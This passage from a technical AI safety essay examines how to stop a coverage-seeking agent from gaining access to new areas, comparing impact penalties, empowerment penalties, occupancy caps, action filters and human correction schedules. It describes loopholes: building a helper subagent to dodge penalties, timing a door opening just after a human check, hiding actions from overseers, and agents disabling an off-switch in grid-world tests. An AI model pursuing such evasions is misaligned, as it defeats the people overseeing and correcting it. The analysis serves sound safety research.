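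Putting a cost on opening the door can backfire. Even if opening it uses up the whole budget, the agent does better with 110 harmless rooms and no hazardous ones (4.700 nats) than with the door shut and the budget intact (4.379 nats). With no budget left for hazardous rooms, it spends more time behind the door than if opening had been free.

Charging the agent 200 for opening the door, twice the budget, would keep it shut if the limit applied to every run. But if the limit and the score are both averages over many runs, the agent can open the door in 45% of runs and spend those entirely behind it, then spend the rest in the 60 harmless open rooms. This covers all 110 harmless rooms evenly at an average cost of 91, which is within the budget of 100, so the designer has to ban opening the door to keep it shut.

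A cost for leaving the permitted rooms, if it has its own budget of zero, covers a window that the designer overlooked, which a ban on opening one door does not. The agent could still spend 10% of its time in hazardous rooms, but it would gain nothing from any way out. It would also have no reason to leave the exits shut, so it might still open one if it tries handles at random.

### Charging for changes in what the agent could achieve

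Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that doesn't need a list of doors. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It then charges the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ is doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The penalty is how much acting changes what the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals, as a share of what it could achieve after doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

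The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues designed it this way because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The tests of AUP used five small grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The world most relevant to power had an off-switch that the agent could disable. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, as did a version that learned by trial and error without a model.

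The version without a model failed because it compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. After one idle step, it could still have disabled the switch, so the measured difference was tiny. The planning agent instead compared disabling the switch with waiting all nine steps, by which time the agent would have been shut off.

Planning further ahead doesn't help with the door in the building, because the agent can still open the door however long it waits. If the door takes one step to open, opening it now instead of later increases the reward the agent can expect for any goal by at most one step's reward. With γ at 0.996, as in the experiments, the total it could collect equals about 250 steps' reward, so the change is at most 0.4%. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is less than 0.003, while completing the task earned 1. Unless the designer makes λ far larger, the penalty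 will barely discourage the agent from opening the door.

A designer could avoid this problem by assuming that a shut door stays shut when calculating what the agent could achieve. But random goals measure access poorly when an agent already has 100 rooms, because opening the door barely raises its POWER.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* gives some evidence that AUP works without a perfect model. Its agents played SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die around the player. With a single automatically generated auxiliary goal, AUP reduced side effects in four tasks to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's level. In the task where side effects fell to 39%, it also earned 11% more reward. When the penalty was too high, the agent stopped moving.

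In SafeLife, side effects were disturbances to patterns of green cells, so these results are about damage. Neither study measured whether AUP stops an agent from gaining access to new areas. In a later thesis, Turner considers whether people can build agents that don't seek power on their own, but demonstrates AUP in the same two kinds of world.

*Appendix*, a forum post on how a subagent could get powerful, argues that an agent can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent can then become very powerful without triggering it either. The agent in the building could set another robot to open the door. Once that robot is running, the door will open whatever the agent does next, so going through it hardly differs from doing nothing.

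The helper may have to keep the first agent's measured abilities steady to avoid a penalty, but it's unclear how much this would limit the helper. A coverage seeker also has less use for a powerful helper than most agents do. If its state description records only its own location, the seeker gains only from the doors the helper opens, not from where the helper goes.

### Adjusting the weight of the penalty

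A fixed λ is hard to choose, so Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it during use. They replace the auxiliary goals with several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and add up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After every step, they update the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm observed at that step, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is a step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls slowly otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most α if the default action is always harmless and the overseers can tell it apart from every alternative.

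The experiments used text games from MACHIAVELLI, with one language model playing and five weaker ones overseeing it. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Accepted rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |

The method roughly halved violations with little or no loss of reward, though the strictest target reduced reward more. The overseers checked for problems with harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, but none was assigned to check for gains in power.

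This method would have difficulty limiting power even with an overseer assigned to it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of violations is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and opening a door raises a similar problem. An accepted rate of 5% allows 50 violations in 1,000 steps, but the agent needs only one to have the new rooms for the rest of its run, and the weight rises only after the door is open.

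*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) ranks the agent's objectives in strict order, which avoids having to choose a weight that trades impact against reward. The five objectives are deferring to people, keeping the agent's off-switch accessible to them, telling the truth, having a low impact, and earning a limited task reward. A belief-based version of AUP measures the impact. No amount of reward can make up for a loss on a higher objective, which matters for a coverage seeker because its marginal reward for an unvisited state has no upper limit. However, if ordinary movement also had a small measured impact, the strict order could stop the agent from exploring at all.

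### Charging for empowerment

The door is much easier to detect with empowerment than with random goals. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested penalizing empowerment so that an agent would avoid positions where it could easily cause harm. In the paper's example, people might want a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if the robot has no plan to do any mopping inside.

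Opening the door raises the building agent's one-step empowerment by 0.405 nats, the same amount it adds to coverage when there is no constraint. If the designer penalizes the agent for the highest empowerment it reaches during the run, a weight of 1 exactly cancels the gain in coverage. With any higher weight, the agent leaves the door shut.

Banning hazardous rooms raises the coverage gained by opening the door to 0.606 nats. Opening it still adds only 0.405 nats of empowerment, because the ban leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. The weight on empowerment must now be about 1.5 to keep the door shut. If a designer had set it to 1.2, adding the ban would cause the agent to open a door it had previously left shut.

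Penalizing empowerment at every step is less effective, because the agent can visit the old rooms first and open the door late. At a weight of 1, it keeps the door open for the last 25% of the run, or the last 36% under the ban. Even at a weight of 10, it keeps the door open for just under 1% of the run. The penalty applies only while the door is open, so a short visit is still worthwhile.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also describes a perverse result of penalizing empowerment: an agent might destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. Similarly, if the agent in the building could brick up rooms and were penalized for its empowerment at every step, it would gain by bricking up the 40 hazardous rooms it was no longer allowed to enter, even if people needed them. Doing so would lower its empowerment by 0.511 nats without reducing its coverage.

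Empowerment also measures how precisely an agent can control the world, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. In another example from the same source, a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment. Conversely, an agent would have maximum empowerment if somebody nearby wrote down everything it did. Turner and colleagues add that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

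If the door led only to a fuse box that counted as one more state, opening it would add just 0.01 nats of empowerment. The gain in coverage would be equally small, so the agent would put little effort into reaching the fuse box. But if the door were easy to open and the penalty too weak, the agent would certainly try the fuse box eventually.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests penalizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. This would penalize the ability to break a vase but not the ability to move it and put it back. But opening a door that the agent can shut again is not destructive, so this penalty might not cover access at all. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* considers penalizing only reductions in empowerment and finds that this would miss some side effects. This approach would also let the agent gain any amount of power without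 penalty.

### Limiting time in each state

Another option is to limit occupancy directly, as Qin and colleagues do. Their algorithm keeps a separate penalty for each state, which rises whenever the agent spends more than the permitted time there. An ordinary cost limit would need a separate cost function for each state to do the same.

In one test, electric vehicles drove through Manhattan on a map with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The designers limited how many vehicles could gather at each station and how much time they could spend with low batteries. Three cost-based methods kept the batteries charged but overcrowded some stations. The method with separate prices met both limits and earned the highest reward. These agents had destinations to reach, so the test doesn't show how the method would work with a coverage-seeking agent.

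If the designer of the building caps time in each new room at 0.1% of the run and sets no other limits, the agent can spend at most 5% of its time behind the door, down from 33%. But opening the door is still worth 0.164 nats, about 40% of what it was worth before. The cap reduces the incentive to open the door by a smaller proportion than it reduces the time spent behind it, because spreading a little time over many new rooms is efficient for a coverage seeker.

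Limiting time also does little about places where one visit is enough. If there were a master key behind the door, even a cap of 0.1% would allow the agent one step there in every 1,000, which is enough to take the key. The designer can respond by capping the time the agent spends holding the key rather than near it. The caps can use a more detailed description of the world than the coverage objective does, so a designer could reward the agent for visiting locations while limiting how long it holds keys, keeps doors open, or has a large stock of fuel.

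A cap of zero on holding the key amounts to a ban, but the algorithm has to learn how to enforce it. Every state's penalty starts at zero and rises only after the agent has spent too much time there. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations early in training. These may not matter much at a crowded charging station, but an agent that gets hold of the key may copy it before the penalty rises.

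### Permitting only listed actions

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule before the agent acts. A learner proposes an action, and a separate program, the guardian, checks whether the rule permits that action in the current state. If not, the guardian carries out the nearest permitted action instead. The learner also estimates future rewards as if it will take only permitted actions from then on.

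Cai and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where every state has at least one permitted action, these estimates converge to the best values the rule allows. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, they measured how many steps agents took before their first safety violation. The median was 9,634 with the guardian and 4,156 with the best alternative. They report that the guarded agent covered more states than agents under other safety methods, and nearly as many as an unguarded one.

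The coverage result is encouraging, but it comes from agents seeking game scores. The draft also looks unfinished, with two figures still captioned "ready to fill". A rule against unlocking anything could close off much of the world to an agent, unlike a rule against losing a life in a game, which may leave almost all of the game open.

In the building, the rule could permit the agent only to move between the 60 harmless rooms on its side of the door. The door would stay shut, and the agent's entropy would be 4.094 nats, compared with 4.700 if it could also use the 50 harmless rooms behind the door. Missing those rooms is a serious loss for a method meant to find out what is possible in an environment.

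People can recover some of this coverage by inspecting the new rooms themselves and then permitting the agent to open the door. The agent would then gain power, but with somebody's approval. This works only if people can recognize an unlocking action. Permitted actions can also combine in unexpected ways. For instance, an agent that is allowed to push boxes might push one onto a switch that opens the door, if the box is heavy enough to hold the switch down.

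The guardian also leaves the learner free to propose any action. If somebody turns the guardian off, nothing else prevents the agent from opening the door.

### Working out what the designer left out

Some methods are meant to fill in the missing costs. One of them, inverse reward design, treats the written objective as evidence of what people wanted, not as a complete statement of it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says this avoids negative side effects "to some degree". If a designer had only the 100 open rooms in mind, the objective gives little evidence about the rooms behind the door, so a cautious agent should treat those rooms as possible hazards.

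If the agent is cautious enough to assign every new room the full cost of a hazard, it behaves under a 10% budget as if the designer had listed those rooms, and spends 5.6% of its time behind the door. But if those visits convince it that the rooms are harmless, the share returns to 40.9%. Caution about physical hazards therefore only delays the agent's use of its new access.

This caution also conflicts with the agent's purpose, since a coverage seeker is supposed to visit unfamiliar places. One way to reconcile the two is to judge familiarity by features. An agent could then freely enter a new office that looks like the old ones but stay away from a room full of unknown machinery. For limiting power, though, the relevant feature is whether anyone has given the agent access. If the agent's measure of familiarity left that out, an ordinary office behind a locked door would look familiar.

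Inverse constrained learning uses demonstrations instead. If people consistently avoid something their apparent goal calls for, the algorithm infers that a constraint forbids it. Suppose a demonstrator is trying to cover the whole building, and somebody records their location at 20 random times. If all 150 rooms were allowed, the chance of never seeing them behind the door would be (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. Their absence from that area in all 20 observations would therefore be strong evidence that the area as a whole is off limits.

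The same observations provide almost no evidence about any single room. Even if the demonstrator were free to use a particular room, there would be an 87% chance of not seeing them there in any of the 20 observations. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 450 observations. The algorithm therefore needs some reason to group the rooms together, such as the door they share.

Real people rarely walk around a building to cover it evenly. They may avoid a room because they have no work there, and the algorithm could mistake this for a prohibition. That mistake would at least limit the agent's access. The opposite mistake is more worrying. Staff with keys open doors all day, so an agent that learns from them may infer that opening doors is fine. The designer could reduce this risk by using demonstrations from people who have only the permissions the agent is meant to have.

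### Revising the objective along the way

All of these methods can leave something out, so people may need to correct the agent while it runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems show how optimizing an incomplete proxy can go wrong, also worked out when regular corrections prevent this. In their model, people check the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keep the robot's objective, replace it, or switch the robot off.

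Corrections alone do not guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of something people value for a tiny gain in its proxy. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute left out of its proxy only to free resources for the attributes included in it.

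The proxy must also contain the attributes to which people are currently most sensitive. Sensitivity means how much utility rises per unit of the shared resource:

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

In the recommendation example, each sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). At the start, this is 1/6 for ad revenue and engagement, and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to begin with revenue and engagement. Utility peaks when the sensitivities become equal, so the designers should switch the system off then.

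The robot must also not change the world too quickly for the people correcting it to react, and it must not hinder them from changing its objective. If it meets these conditions and can hold every omitted attribute constant, repeated revisions of its objective lead to the best possible outcome. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding these attributes constant is difficult when nobody has a complete list of them.

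Opening a door breaks the condition about speed, because the number of rooms the agent can reach grows by half in a single step. Suppose people check on the agent every 100 steps of a 1,000-step run and permanently lock the door if they find it open. If the agent opens the door just after a check, it can spend almost 10% of its run behind the door, which gives it about 63% of the full gain in coverage.

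Delayed reports cause a similar problem for automatic corrections. Overman and Bayati prove that if reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the limit on the average rate of harm after t steps loosens by about D/t. This increase is negligible in a long deployment, but in a run of 1,000 steps with reports up to 100 steps late, it raises the limit by about 10 percentage points.

A slow lock gives people more time: if it takes 150 steps to pick, at least one check takes place while the door is still shut. But an agent that foresees the checks has a reason to hide what it is doing, and hiding it would break the condition that the agent must not hinder correction. People can avoid depending on the timing by requiring the agent to ask before it starts on any lock.
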